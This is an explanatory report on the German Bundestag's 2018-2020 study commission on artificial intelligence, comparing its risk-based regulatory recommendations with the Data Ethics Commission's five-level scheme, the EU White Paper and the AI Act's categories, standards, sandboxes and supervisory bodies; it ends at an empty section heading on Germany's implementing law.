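# The German Bundestag's study commission on AI: its proposals for regulation and the risk-based approach

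## What was the study commission, and which proposals for regulating AI did it have before it?

The Study Commission on Artificial Intelligence advised the Bundestag, Germany's federal parliament, from 2018 to 2020. Half of its members were members of parliament and half were outside experts. It examined how artificial intelligence (AI) affects business, government, health care, work, transport and the media, and advised on how to regulate it. In the same years the European Commission, the EU's executive, which proposes EU laws, was working towards common European rules. Its *Weißbuch zur Künstlichen Intelligenz*, known in English as the White Paper, set out its ideas for consultation on 19 February 2020. In 2024 the EU passed its general law on AI, the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689). The German and European plans both followed a risk-based approach, in which legal duties grow with the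 harm that a use of AI may cause.

### Mandate, members and method

The Bundestag can set up a study commission (Enquete-Kommission) to prepare decisions on large and important subjects, and must do so if a quarter of its members ask for one, under rule 56 of its rules of procedure (*GO-BT*). A Bundestag brochure describes the main task of these commissions as gathering information on technical, economic and social developments, showing parliament how it might regulate them and recommending political decisions. The recommendations are not binding, so the Bundestag, the federal government and the European Commission are free to ignore them.

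On 28 June 2018, the Bundestag voted to set up a study commission on AI, according to the minutes in its *Plenarprotokoll 19/42* (2018). The governing Christian Democrats (CDU/CSU) and Social Democrats (SPD) had proposed it in motion 19/2978, together with two opposition parties, the liberal FDP and the left-wing Die Linke. All parliamentary groups voted for the motion, after the house had rejected an amendment by the Greens. The Bundestag's English summary of the final report (2020) says the commission was set up on 26 June. That is probably the date of the motion, since the motion with the next number, the Bundestag's *Einsetzung einer Enquete-Kommission „Berufliche Bildung in der digitalen Arbeitswelt“* (2018), for a study commission on vocational training, has that date. The members first met on 27 September 2018, according to the SPD-Fraktion's press release *Bundestag setzt Enquete-Kommission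 Künstliche Intelligenz ein* (2018).

The commission was to examine AI and its social, economic and ecological effects, and to develop recommendations for lawmakers. The two governing parties differed somewhat in emphasis. In the SPD-Fraktion's *Künstliche Intelligenz ist was wir daraus machen* (2018), issued on the day of the vote, Sören Bartol called for democratic control of AI, a legal framework and a supervisory body to prevent abuse and discrimination. Hansjörg Durz of the CDU/CSU told the Bundestag that the debate should be open to innovation and start from the opportunities, though he also spoke of responsibility towards society. René Röspel of the SPD warned in the same debate that two years was very little time for such a broad subject.

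The study commission had 19 members of parliament and 19 experts, which made it unusually large, since Rule 56 recommends no more than nine experts. Andreas Steier, a CDU member of the commission, describes the experts as coming from business, science and society. The Bundestag's official list of project groups, *Besetzung der Projektgruppen der Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz*, lists them alongside the politicians under the parliamentary groups, not as a separate, non-party bench. When the CDU/CSU disagreed with the majority on data and on parts of the legal advice, eight members of parliament and six experts signed its objection.

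Most of the detailed work took place in six project groups, which met in parallel:

- AI and business
- AI and government, including public administration and security
- AI and health
- AI and work, education and research
- AI and mobility
- AI and the media

Members of opposition parties chaired some of the six groups. Daniela Kluckert of the FDP led the group on mobility and Joana Cotar of the right-wing AfD the group on the media, while Röspel led the one on work. Each group wrote its own report with its own recommendations. The members then covered the topics common to all six groups, including data, risk, law and ethics, in a general report. Advice on regulation is therefore spread across several reports. The general report has chapters on risk and on law, but the health group also dealt with liability and the approval of medical systems, and the media group with the regulation of platforms.

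Schröder and Röspel (2020) count 94 meetings of the study commission and its project groups. Because of the pandemic, many of these took place online from spring 2020, and planned focus groups and a trip to Russia and Finland were cancelled. The members presented their findings in public on 28 September 2020. The full report of about 800 pages followed on 28 October as Bundestag document 19/23700. It came with 71 dissenting opinions (Sondervoten), in which members recorded where they disagreed with the report, and 6 replies to these opinions.

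Lothar Schröder, a trade union expert on the study commission, and Röspel published their own selection of extracts a month later, for readers in the unions. They kept the original wording and chose passages partly for their relevance to working life. Schröder also scored the report against 21 demands of his union, ver.di, and found 15 met, four partly met and two not met. The two unmet demands were for state-funded part-time work for training and for the encouragement and protection of whistleblowers. This is one member's assessment, made only from the perspective of labour.

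### What the study commission meant by AI

The members decided not to define AI. According to the Bundestag, they found the term awkward, emotionally charged and likely to raise exaggerated hopes and fears. They agreed instead on a working description, extracts of which are given by Schröder and Röspel. It describes AI systems as hardware, software or a combination of both, designed by humans to solve complex problems and tasks in the digital or physical world. These systems take in, process and analyse data and then respond with suitable behaviour, which people often find hard to follow.

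The report narrows this down to learning systems and uses "AI system" to mean a learning system. People write down the steps an ordinary program follows from input to output, but they give a learning system only a configuration to start from. The system trains on data to work out how to perform its task, and adjusts the way it functions as it learns. The report describes this adjustment as continuous, although many developers sell systems that no longer learn after training. The difference matters for regulation because an inspection before sale doesn't cover changes that a system makes by learning afterwards.

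The study commission also limited itself to "weak" AI, built for particular tasks, that was already in use or could realistically be in use within a few years. Its members wrote in 2020, two years before the release of ChatGPT, that no existing system came anywhere near human abilities and that scientists disagreed about how near one could ever come. The members thought AI with near-human abilities very unlikely in the short or medium term. This view shaped their advice on regulation. They had in mind a system with a known purpose in a known setting, such as a diagnostic tool in a clinic or driver assistance in a car.

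### The law already in force

The report's legal chapter begins by stating that existing law already applies to the development and use of AI. The extracts in Schröder and Röspel list data protection law, the civil code, competition and copyright law, equal treatment law and, in companies, the rights of works councils. Some products also fall under sector-specific regulation, meaning rules and authorities for a single field. The report's examples are the EU regulation on medical devices and the German road traffic act.

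European law already had a procedure for many products, and later proposals for AI borrowed heavily from it. Before a product goes on sale, its maker must show that it meets the legal requirements, a check called the conformity assessment. The maker can carry out this check alone for some products, but an independent body has to take part for others. The law usually states the requirements in general terms, and a harmonised standard, which is a European technical standard, fills in the detail. A maker who follows the standard is presumed to have met the legal requirements. Once the product is on sale, a national market surveillance authority can inspect it and order changes or a withdrawal. If the product still injures someone, liability law determines who pays. In some cases strict liability applies, which is a duty to pay for damage without proof of fault.

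Existing law did not say in general which AI systems needed further regulation. The study commission had two proposals before it, and the Bundestag names the work of those who made them as part of the context for the commission's own work.

### The Data Ethics Commission's five levels

The older proposal came from the Data Ethics Commission, a separate expert body of the German federal government, which reported in October 2019. It started from criticality, that is, how much harm a system could do in a particular use. Criticality in this sense depends on how likely the harm is and on how severe it would be. The Data Ethics Commission looked at algorithmic systems of every kind, so that a scoring formula written by hand could fall under its scheme as well as a learning system. It sorted them into five levels:

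- Level 1, no or negligible potential for harm: no special measures.
- Level 2, some potential for harm: measures such as duties of transparency, a published risk assessment, or inspections while the system is in use.
- Level 3, regular or significant potential for harm: further measures, such as official approval before use.
- Level 4, serious potential for harm: still further measures, such as a live interface through which the authorities can monitor the system continuously.
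- Level 5, untenable potential for harm: a complete or partial ban.

Each of these levels is a risk class, fixed in advance, and a system's class determines the duties that apply to it. The measures build on one another from level 2 to level 4. The scheme spares moderately risky systems the burdens placed on very dangerous ones, but somebody has to draw four boundaries and defend them. A company whose system is assigned to level 2 can start using it, while a competitor whose similar system is assigned to level 3 may have to wait for approval.

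In the White Paper, the European Commission mentioned the German five-level plan among several national initiatives but did not adopt the five levels. It warned that differing national rules could split the single market if the EU did not act.

### The White Paper's high-risk category

The European Commission proposed dividing AI applications into two categories. High-risk applications would have to meet a list of binding requirements. All other applications would remain subject to existing law, and their providers could earn a voluntary quality label. In general, an application would count as high-risk only if it met two criteria, one about its sector and one about its use.

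A system meets the sector test if it operates in a field where significant risks are to be expected, given what people typically do there. The law would list these fields exhaustively, and the EU would review the list from time to time. The White Paper's examples are health care, transport, energy and parts of the public sector, such as asylum, border control, the courts and social security.

The use test is whether, within that field, the system is used in a way that is likely to create significant risks. A hospital is in a listed sector, but a fault in its appointment software will not normally endanger anyone seriously enough to justify new legislation. The assessment could cover three kinds of effect on the people concerned: legal or similarly significant effects on their rights; a risk of injury, death or significant material or non-material damage; and effects they cannot reasonably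 avoid.

Because both tests had to be met, a dangerous system in an unlisted sector would not have counted as high-risk. The European Commission therefore made exceptions for some uses, which would count as high-risk in any sector. The exceptions it named were AI in recruitment and in other situations that affect workers' rights, and remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd from a distance, together with other intrusive surveillance technology.

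The requirements for high-risk applications fell under six headings:

- Training data: data broad enough to cover the situations the system will meet, and representative enough to avoid discrimination.
- Records: documentation of the data and of the methods of programming, training and testing, and in some cases the data sets themselves, so that authorities can trace a decision back.
- Information: a clear account of what the system can do, where its limits lie and how accurate it is, and notice to people that they are dealing with a machine.
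- Robustness and accuracy: reproducible results, and the ability to cope with errors and attacks.
- Human oversight: for example, review by a person before a decision takes effect, the possibility of review afterwards, or a way to stop the system while it is running.
- Special rules for particular uses, above all remote biometric identification.

Under the European Commission's proposals, makers would have had to prove compliance in a conformity assessment before sale, and national authorities would have supervised the market. In parallel, the European Commission asked whether some AI systems needed strict liability. Unlike the Data Ethics Commission, it did not propose banning any class of systems. On remote biometric identification in public places, it announced only a European debate about the circumstances, if any, that might justify it.

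The two schemes would have treated a system that helps decide on bank loans differently. Under the German plan, its criticality level would have depended on the harm it could do to applicants, whatever the sector. Under the European plan, its treatment depended first on whether finance was on the list of sectors, and the European Commission had not named finance among its examples. If lawmakers had left finance out and made no exception for credit, the bank would have had no new duties, however many people the system turned away. The European plan was easier to apply, because a company outside the listed sectors and the exceptions would have known that the new requirements did not apply to it without having to measure criticality.

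### The Bundestag's resolution of September 2020

A third text from the same months is easy to confuse with the study commission's advice. The CDU/CSU and the SPD responded to the White Paper with a motion, the Bundestag's *Zukunftstechnologie Künstliche Intelligenz als Erfolgsfaktor für ein starkes und innovatives Europa* (2020), which they tabled on 8 September 2020. On 11 September parliament debated it for about half an hour and adopted it without sending it to a committee. According to the minutes, the Bundestag's *Stenografischer Bericht, 174. Sitzung* (2020), only the governing parties voted in favour. The FDP and Die Linke voted against, and the AfD and the Greens abstained.

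The vote came less than seven weeks before the study commission's report appeared. Petra Sitte of Die Linke, who belonged to one of the project groups, objected mainly to this timing. She told the Bundestag that an expert who had worked on the study commission for two years would feel mocked, and she saw no reason for the hurry, since the European Commission's consultation had already closed in June. She also thought the study commission had reached a more balanced view than the motion, which she found too close to business interests. Anna Christmann of the Greens, another project group member, said that the study commission's discussions went further. Both spoke for the opposition, but their account of the procedure matches the dates.

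The resolution is the governing majority's position, addressed to the federal government and the European Commission. It did not come from the study commission, though some of the same people were involved. Ronja Kemmer of the CDU/CSU, who opened the debate in favour of the resolution, also signed her group's dissenting opinion in the study commission's report. In the motion, the governing parties doubted whether two levels of risk were enough and asked the Bundestag to have the question examined in light of the Data Ethics Commission's recommendations and those the study commission had yet to deliver.

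## How did the study commission want AI to be regulated according to risk?

The study commission wanted binding requirements only for high-risk applications of AI. It wanted legal transparency requirements to depend on a system's criticality. The members took the White Paper as their starting point and wanted Germany to help develop it further. They disagreed about whether the law should sort AI systems into risk classes in advance, as the AI Act later did.

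### The recommendations on risk

The recommendations on risk are in chapter 4.5 of the general report. According to the extracts in Schröder and Röspel, the members wanted Germany to press for a single EU strategy, developed from the White Paper, that would cover both the general risks of AI and the risks particular to certain sectors. They named certification, official approval and voluntary commitments as possible instruments. A company can't sell a product that needs approval until an authority approves it, whereas a voluntary commitment binds only the companies that make one. The recommendation does not specify which instrument suits which level of risk.

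The members also recommended better risk management inside companies and public authorities, through standards and the exchange of good practice.

The commission also warned against a blanket suspicion of AI systems and wanted to keep regulation proportionate by limiting requirements to high-risk applications. Lawmakers were to justify any demand for transparency and traceability by how critical the system is in its particular use. For example, two companies might use the same image recognition software, one to sort holiday photos and the other to look for tumours in X-rays. The photo company would owe its customers little or no explanation, but a clinic that buys the X-ray product would need to know what images the developers trained it on and how often it misses a tumour.

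The two halves of this recommendation are not fully consistent. If the duties are limited to high-risk applications, none apply below that threshold. But criticality is a matter of degree, so a moderately critical system might deserve a moderate amount of transparency. The members may have meant that the duties start at the threshold and then increase with criticality, but the wording leaves this open.

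According to the Bundestag's summary, the commission also recommended in the same chapter that lawmakers review the existing rules for each sector and extend them where AI creates additional risks in a specific use. The restriction to additional risks narrows the recommendation considerably. An infusion pump can kill a patient without AI, and medical device law already covers that danger. New rules would be needed only for risks that the learning system adds, for instance if nobody can reconstruct why the pump changed the dose.

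Schröder judged that the report fully met his union's demand for a binding check, before any use of AI, of whether it creates dangers. This seems a generous reading of chapter 4.5, which limits requirements to high-risk applications and does not oblige every user of AI to carry out such a check, although somebody would have to examine a system to know whether its risk is high.

### The dispute over risk classes

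The Bundestag's summary describes the "general and ex ante categorisation" of AI systems into risk classes as "controversial" among the commission's members. The Data Ethics Commission had recommended such a categorisation, with five levels. The summary does not name the parties or experts on either side or give their reasons. The CDU/CSU and Die Linke attached dissenting opinions to other chapters of the summary, but nobody attached one to the chapter on regulation, so both sides could apparently accept a text that left their disagreement unresolved.

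The wording covers two objections. A member could object to general classes that apply across all sectors, but still want the authorities for medical devices to have their own classes. Another could object to fixing any class in advance, because the risk becomes clear only once somebody uses the system for a particular purpose.

Some of the project groups readily used risk classes. The group on AI and government wanted a risk classification for every system the state uses that is based on a statistical model produced by machine learning. The class would determine how transparent and traceable the system had to be. The group argued that the state's sovereign powers give it a special duty of care. It also wanted authorities to buy and operate AI on the basis of a classification model. They would define a system's purpose and its measures of quality and fairness, assess its effects, examine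 the data, and keep evaluating it in use. If necessary, they would redesign the system or stop using it.

Even this group did not set its threshold consistently. In one recommendation, it demanded information about the underlying data, the type and quality of the input, and the quality criteria for high-risk systems. In a later passage, it demanded the same information for every system with more than trivial potential for harm. A program that sorts parking permit applications might well fall between these two thresholds.

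The group on work suggested that companies could adapt the Data Ethics Commission's five levels and use them as a guide when deciding on particular systems. But companies should also examine the possible benefits for different groups in the workplace, so that their rules take account of both opportunities and risks. The original levels measure only harm. If a system relieved warehouse workers of heavy lifting but also recorded their every movement, the original scheme would assign it a criticality level without considering the benefit of less lifting.

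In a summary of its findings, the Bundestag's *Projektgruppe „KI und Arbeit, Bildung, Forschung“* (2020), the same group doubted how much lawmakers could foresee, because the uses of AI were too varied and its development too fast. It concluded that lawmakers should concentrate on the essential conditions and enable others, such as employers, unions and standards bodies, to work out the details. The group did not direct this argument at risk classes, but it bears on them, because a list that parliament writes today may omit the applications that matter most in five years.

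The dispute is partly about who bears the uncertainty. With fixed classes, a company can learn its duties before it spends money on development. Without them, it must judge its own system and may learn years later that an authority or a court disagrees. But fixed classes shift the difficulty to lawmakers, who have to judge thousands of uses they have never seen.

Criticality is also hard to measure in advance because it depends on people's circumstances. In its paper *Kritikalität von KI-Systemen*, the Plattform Lernende Systeme, a German network of AI experts, proposed two dimensions, the possible harm to people and other important legal interests, and how much freedom of action the individual has. If one bank's software turns someone down, they can try another bank, but they cannot go elsewhere if the only job centre in town turns them down. The same software would be more critical in the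 job centre, and a risk class based on the software alone would not reflect this.

Regulating by risk also requires deciding how much risk a society should accept. In *Risikoregulierung der KI*, a reply from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology to the White Paper, Orwat, Folberth and colleagues (2020) treated risk regulation as a matter of normative challenges and political decisions. Engineers can estimate how often a system errs, but deciding whether it is acceptable to wrongly reject one applicant in a hundred requires a value judgement. Regulators who sort systems into risk levels have to make such a judgement at every boundary between levels.

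Outside the study commission, the German debate was moving towards more risk levels. In its reply to the White Paper, the federal government called for more than two, echoing doubts in the governing parties' resolution. With only two levels, lawmakers have to choose between the full set of duties and none. The government's position was therefore closer to the Data Ethics Commission's than to that of the study commission members who rejected general risk classes.

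### The categories of the AI Act

The European Commission abandoned the White Paper's two categories in its draft law of April 2021. Engelhard and Schiemann (2022), in *EU-Kommissionsvorschlag einer Verordnung für Künstliche Intelligenz*, describe the draft's four categories as a more differentiated division than the one in the White Paper. The final AI Act kept this basic structure. Its text, which Universität Potsdam's *Die Bestimmungen der KI-VO (EU) 2024/1689 und die jeweils zugehörigen Erwägungsgründe* (2025) prints together with the matching recitals, provides for:

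- Prohibited practices: among others, certain kinds of harmful manipulation, social scoring, emotion recognition at work and in schools with exceptions for medical and safety reasons, and the untargeted collection of facial images from the internet to build databases.
- High-risk systems: strict requirements for the system itself and duties for its provider and for the organisation that uses it.
- Systems with transparency duties: for example, chatbots whose users must learn that they are dealing with a machine, and software that generates deepfakes.
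- All other systems: hardly any new duties, though companies can adopt voluntary codes of conduct.

A system can become high-risk under the AI Act in two ways. The first applies when the AI is a safety component of a product such as a lift or a medical device, or is itself such a product, and EU product law requires an independent body to check that product. This comes fairly close to the study commission's preference for building on sectoral rules, because existing product law determines which systems the AI Act covers.

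The other way is a list of uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and the courts together with democratic processes. The list names particular uses within each area, such as assessing a person's creditworthiness, rather than making the whole area high-risk. The AI Act thus covers the bank loan software that the White Paper's sector test might have missed.

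Lawmakers narrowed this list with an exemption. A listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, including by materially influencing the outcome of a decision. This can apply where the system performs only a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already completed, detects patterns in earlier decisions without replacing the human assessment, or prepares an assessment. The exemption never applies if the system profiles people, meaning that it automatically evaluates personal characteristics such as their performance at work. Providers decide whether their system qualifies, but must document their reasons and register the system.

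The AI Act therefore combines the two approaches that divided the study commission. Lawmakers fixed the classes in advance, but the exemption allows the particular use to be assessed. The Act defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity, much like the Data Ethics Commission's idea of criticality. The provider of a listed system needs to calculate probability and severity to find the system's class only if it wants to use the exemption.

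The high-risk category has no further levels, so a system that marks school exams must meet the same types of requirements as one that helps decide on asylum applications. Providers can take a system's intended purpose into account when meeting them, and human oversight measures must match the risks. This leaves some room for the study commission's idea of scaling requirements to criticality, though a five-level system would leave more.

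Classifying AI systems by risk has remained laborious since the AI Act was passed. For the appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business Safe Bets*, researchers used a language model to classify the riskiest use cases of 628 German AI start-ups, then checked every classification by hand. They noted that nobody could yet reliably say how AI applications in Germany as a whole are spread across the Act's four risk levels. The Act has therefore only partly delivered the predictability it promised, at least for anyone who wants to know how many companies its strict duties affect.

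### Models without a fixed purpose

Chapter 4.5 ties requirements to a system's criticality in its particular use. This works for a diagnostic tool but not for a large language model, which the same customer may use to write a poem and to assess a tenant. The developer cannot know all these uses when it releases the model. The study commission had limited itself to AI for particular tasks, so its recommendations do not address this problem.

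The AI Act sets separate duties for general-purpose AI models. Lawmakers added the chapter on these models only in the final negotiations, after millions of people had started using chatbots. Providers must document how they trained and tested a model, give information to companies that build products on it, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Some of these duties do not apply to open-source models.

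Stricter rules apply to models with systemic risk, meaning those whose capabilities could cause large-scale harm across the EU. Their providers must also evaluate the models, including through simulated attacks, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and tampering. The law presumes that a model poses such a risk if training it took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, though the provider can contest this. The European Commission can also designate models below this threshold as posing systemic risk.

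Computing power serves as a proxy for capability, on the assumption that more training makes a model more capable and therefore able to do more damage. It does not measure the probability or severity of harm. A practical advantage is that a developer can count the training operations before anyone uses the model. The ordinary risk categories still apply. If a company turns a language model into a credit scoring tool, the model's provider has the duties for general-purpose models, and the company has those for high-risk systems.

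### Which duties apply in December 2026

The AI Act takes effect in stages. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing several of them, particularly those for high-risk duties, in its *Vorschlag für eine Verordnung des Europäischen Parlaments und des Rates zur Änderung* (2025), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI.

| Duties | Start under the 2024 law | Start under the 2025 proposal |
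|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | 2 February 2025 | unchanged |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | unchanged |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | 2 February 2027 for systems on the market before August 2026 |
| High-risk systems on the list of uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 at the latest |
| High-risk systems under product law | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 at the latest |

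The proposal sets the latest dates on which the duties for high-risk systems could start. They would start earlier if the European Commission found that enough standards and other aids to compliance were available. The listed systems would then have six months and the products twelve. Providers who use the exemption would also not have to register their systems under the proposal, which would make it harder for outsiders to check how often companies declare themselves exempt.

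The bans and the duties for general-purpose models apply in December 2026 in any case, while the high-risk duties under product law do not. Whether the duties for the listed uses apply depends on whether a postponement took legal effect before 2 August 2026. If none did, these duties have applied since that day, although systems already on the market by then are generally covered only after a significant change to their design.

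### An example: software that ranks job applicants

Suppose a company receives 400 applications for one job. Its software, which the developer trained on data about earlier hires, scores every applicant and shows the recruiter the top twenty.

Under the European Commission's White Paper, the software would have been high-risk in any sector, because recruitment was one of the exceptions. Its provider would have had to meet the full list of requirements.

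Chapter 4.5 contains no comparable list, so somebody would first have to judge how critical the software is. The group on work thought that AI could make a workforce more diverse, but also that unbalanced data, false assumptions or an unsuitable model could lead to discrimination against whole groups. For example, if the company mostly hired men in the past, the software may learn to prefer men. The group also cited a survey, which is evidence of distrust but not of harm. In it, 53 percent of working people said they would accept autonomous decisions by computers in spell-checking, but only 6 percent would accept them in the preselection of applicants.

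The study commission's one firm requirement was that humans must continue to decide on personnel matters, according to the Bundestag's summary. In the example, a recruiter makes the final choice, but if she never looks beyond the first twenty names, the software has in effect rejected the other 380 applicants.

The group on government considered it unclear how often officials contradict a system's recommendation and wanted research on the question. According to the legal chapter, the more regularly officials follow the recommendation, the more the recommendation itself burdens the person concerned, and the more likely the authority is to need a statutory basis for using the system. The government group's call for a risk classification of every learning system would also have applied to public employers, whereas a private company using the same software would not automatically have had this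 duty under these recommendations.

The AI Act classifies the software as high-risk because its list of high-risk uses includes filtering applications and evaluating candidates. The exemption does not apply, since scoring applicants is profiling. A program that only converts applicants' documents into a uniform format could be exempt. The provider of the ranking software must manage its risks, examine the training data for bias, document the system and design it so that a person can oversee it. The employer must assign competent people to oversee the system and must inform applicants. Before using the system at the workplace, the employer must also inform the affected employees and their representatives. These rules apply once the duties for listed uses take effect.

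The White Paper and the AI Act both name recruitment in advance, so they reach almost the same result. The study commission's recommendations could lead to a similar result, but only after someone had assessed the particular system.

### Evidence of influence

The study commission's final report appeared in October 2020, eight months after the White Paper and about six months before the draft of the AI Act, so it could have influenced the draft but not the White Paper. Some of the study commission's ideas were public earlier, because it published summaries as its project groups finished their work.

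In the explanatory memorandum to the draft AI Act, the European Commission traced the law back to the political guidelines of its president, Ursula von der Leyen, and to the White Paper. The White Paper mentions the Data Ethics Commission's five levels, so officials in Brussels knew the German scheme, but this does not show that they took the later categories from it.

The argument that the study commission influenced the European Commission rests on similarities between their proposals, such as limiting regulation to high-risk applications and using existing product law. Both ideas were already in the White Paper or in older European law, so the two bodies could have arrived at them independently. The European Commission chose general risk classes fixed in advance, which the study commission had been unable to agree on and which had divided its members most clearly.

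## Who was to set standards, certify AI systems and supervise them?

The study commission wanted to rely mainly on existing institutions. It expected standards and certificates to work for AI as they did for other products, and wanted each sector's authorities to supervise AI in that sector. The AI Act and the German law that implements it kept most of these institutions, but also gave central roles to a new European AI Office and to the Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), which regulates Germany's energy, telecommunications, postal and railway networks.

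### Standards, certificates and labels

A technical standard describes how to make or test something. A certificate confirms that somebody has checked a product or organisation against a standard. The Bundestag's summary gives mainly economic reasons for using both: they help companies launch products quickly and combine technologies from different sectors. The commission's members saw a need to adjust the rules and standards for introducing AI into industrial processes and products.

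In December 2019, according to the Bundestag's interim summary of the group's findings, a majority of the project group on business thought that a quality seal developed by a German association of AI companies could create trust if it had a broader base and more concrete criteria. The group also suggested an international classification of AI products, modelled on the energy label for household appliances. An AI classification would be harder to design, because an energy label grades a refrigerator only on its electricity use, whereas an AI system can be accurate and still treat people unfairly.

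In data protection, the study commission wanted to try voluntary commitments first. Codes of conduct and certificates were to clarify how the existing rules apply to learning systems. After five years, lawmakers were to evaluate the commitments and replace them with legislation if necessary.

Companies that chose to use the White Paper's voluntary quality label would have had to meet its requirements. The Bundestag was more cautious in the resolution of September 2020. It wanted to examine whether a label based on self-assessment could work, and asked for clear rules and measures, based on international standards, before anyone introduced one. It also wanted to avoid purely national labels and preferred a European minimum standard that member states could extend. For low-risk AI, it suggested that industry could regulate itself within a legal framework.

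The AI Act contains no such quality label, only the voluntary codes of conduct.

### Why a system that keeps learning is hard to certify

An inspector who tests a pressure cooker can assume that the next one off the production line will behave the same way and will still do so in a year. With a learning system, changes and malfunctions may appear only after the test phase. The resolution gives two reasons: the setting in which the system learns may change unpredictably, and its developers can hardly predict or control what data it will receive in use.

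Suppose a factory uses a system that learns to predict from sensor readings when a machine will need maintenance. An inspector certifies it in March. Over the summer a sensor develops a fault, and the system gradually learns to ignore signs of overheating. The factory still has its certificate in October, but nobody has tested the system since it changed.

Testing every new version of an AI system would be expensive if the system changed every day, so the governing parties wanted the federal government to promote the certification of processes as well as products. A process certifier examines how a company selects its training data, tests new versions, monitors the system in use and responds to faults. The certificate can remain valid through many updates if the company keeps to the process, but it doesn't prove that any particular version works, since a careful company can still release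 a bad one.

If an AI system stops learning once it is sold, an inspector can test it much like any other product. New conditions can still cause errors; for example, software for reading X-rays may perform worse when a clinic buys a different scanner.

The governing parties saw certification partly as a selling point against Chinese and American competitors, but warned that overly detailed certification could slow innovation. They wanted the EU's cybersecurity agency and its German counterpart, the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), to take part. The European Commission had suggested in the White Paper that systems which learn from experience might need repeated assessments during their lifetime.

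The AI Act combines checks on the product and the process. The provider of a high-risk system must document the system, run a quality management system and monitor performance after sale. A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, but changes through learning do not count as substantial if the provider described them in advance and covered them in the first assessment. If the maintenance system were high-risk, its provider would have to specify in March how it may change by October. Specifying changes in advance works for a system that adjusts a few known values, but less well for one whose developers cannot predict what it will learn.

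### Who carries out the check before sale

The conformity assessment that the White Paper wanted for high-risk applications could include tests, inspections or certification, as well as checks of the algorithms and training data. The study commission had left open which systems needed certification or official approval. Under the AI Act, the procedure depends on the type of system:

- Most systems on the list of high-risk uses: the provider carries out the assessment itself.
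- Biometric systems on the list: the provider can do the assessment alone only if it has fully applied harmonised standards, or substitute specifications from the European Commission. Otherwise, an independent testing body must take part.
- Products such as medical devices: the provider includes the AI requirements in the assessment that product law already demands.

The independent testing bodies are known as notified bodies, because a national authority has to authorise them and notify the European Commission.

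The maker of the software that ranks job applicants would therefore check its own work, sign a declaration and put the CE mark on the product. This is faster and cheaper than an outside inspection, but the first independent expert to examine the software may then be an official following up a complaint.

### How far the standards have come

Self-assessment makes standards more important. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, for example, but does not specify how many errors are acceptable in recruitment software or how a provider should count them.

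In their resolution, the governing parties recommended the German standardisation roadmap for AI as a possible model for Europe. DIN, the German standards institute, was then preparing the first edition with the economics ministry. More than 570 people from business, research, government and civil society worked on the second edition, which identified 122 needs for action. Its nine main topics included testing and certification, medicine, mobility and financial services. The roadmap shows where standards are missing, but a company cannot use it to prove that its product complies with the law.

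The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC are responsible for the harmonised standards. The European Commission originally wanted them by April 2025, but the organisations missed that deadline. In October 2025, they put a draft standard on quality management out for public comment and adopted measures to speed up the remaining work. They aimed to have the key standards available in the last quarter of 2026.

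On that timetable, the key standards would only just be available in December 2026, and companies would have had little time to apply them. Even after a standard is completed, systems that follow it are presumed to comply with the law only once the European Commission has published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Until then, a provider can use the standard but has to show by other means that its system complies. Providers of biometric systems may also have to bring in a notified body.

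### Regulatory sandboxes

The study commission also wanted places where developers could test AI in real conditions. The project groups on business, mobility and health all supported such experimental spaces, as did the chapter on research. Lawmakers were to create the legal framework and help designate suitable places. The business group's examples were a particular hospital, a training company and a motorway. Regulation would be less strict in these places, so researchers could try out theoretical results there under controlled conditions.

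The resolution took up the same idea and asked the European Commission to add an "ecosystem of agility", with room for experiments, to the White Paper's two aims of excellence and trust.

Sandboxes under the AI Act offer less freedom than the business group had in mind. A provider develops and tests its system under a plan agreed with an authority, which advises the provider on the legal requirements. The authority does not fine a provider that follows the plan and the guidance in good faith, but the provider remains liable for any damage.

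In Germany, the Bundesnetzagentur (2026) is setting up a sandbox, mainly for small and medium-sized companies. Its staff help participants identify risks and work out corrective measures. The agency also runs a service desk with an online tool for a first estimate of a system's risk level.

Providers can also test some systems in real conditions outside a sandbox. KI Bundesverband's *Policy Prompt AI Act* (2026), a summary for AI companies, says that under the government's draft law a test would count as approved if the authority did not reply within 30 days. This protects start-ups from slow officials, but some tests may go ahead unexamined if an authority has too few staff.

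### Sectoral authorities as the main supervisors

In chapter 4.5, the study commission recommended that supervision and enforcement should primarily be the job of sectoral authorities that had already developed expertise in their field. It did not give the main role to a new supervisory body, which the SPD's Sören Bartol had wanted. The commission did want a central structure with the power to issue instructions, but to steer AI policy rather than to inspect products.

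The main argument for this arrangement is expertise. An official who supervises medical devices knows how clinics use them and what a missed diagnosis can do to a patient. It may be easier for this official to learn how a neural network works than for an AI specialist to learn medicine. Companies also continue to deal with the same authority. In their resolution, the governing parties similarly asked lawmakers to build on existing approval and supervision and to avoid parallel structures.

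The arrangement works less well where no suitable authority exists. Germany has a supervisor for banks but none for recruitment software. If a supplier sells the same program to hospitals, insurers and schools, three authorities could reach different conclusions about it. Small authorities may struggle to hire even one AI specialist. The study commission's word "primarily" leaves room for another body to fill such gaps, but the recommendation does not name one.

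The White Paper proposed a framework in which national authorities would cooperate, exchange information and give advice on standards. It did not call for a central agency with its own inspectors. Even so, the governing parties were sceptical of a central European supervisory body in their resolution and considered closer cooperation between existing authorities more efficient. They mentioned the work of Germany's Federal Institute for Occupational Safety and Health as an example.

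The AI Act largely takes this approach to individual applications. National market surveillance authorities supervise them and can recall products, as Fetic (2026) explained in a statement to the Bundestag. A European AI Board of national representatives promotes consistent practice.

Lawmakers chose central supervision for general-purpose models. The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, oversees their providers. A sectoral authority would be poorly placed to do this, since the same language model can be used in banks, clinics and schools. The office supervises companies directly from Brussels, although it is not the kind of independent agency the resolution had in mind.

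### Germany's implementing law

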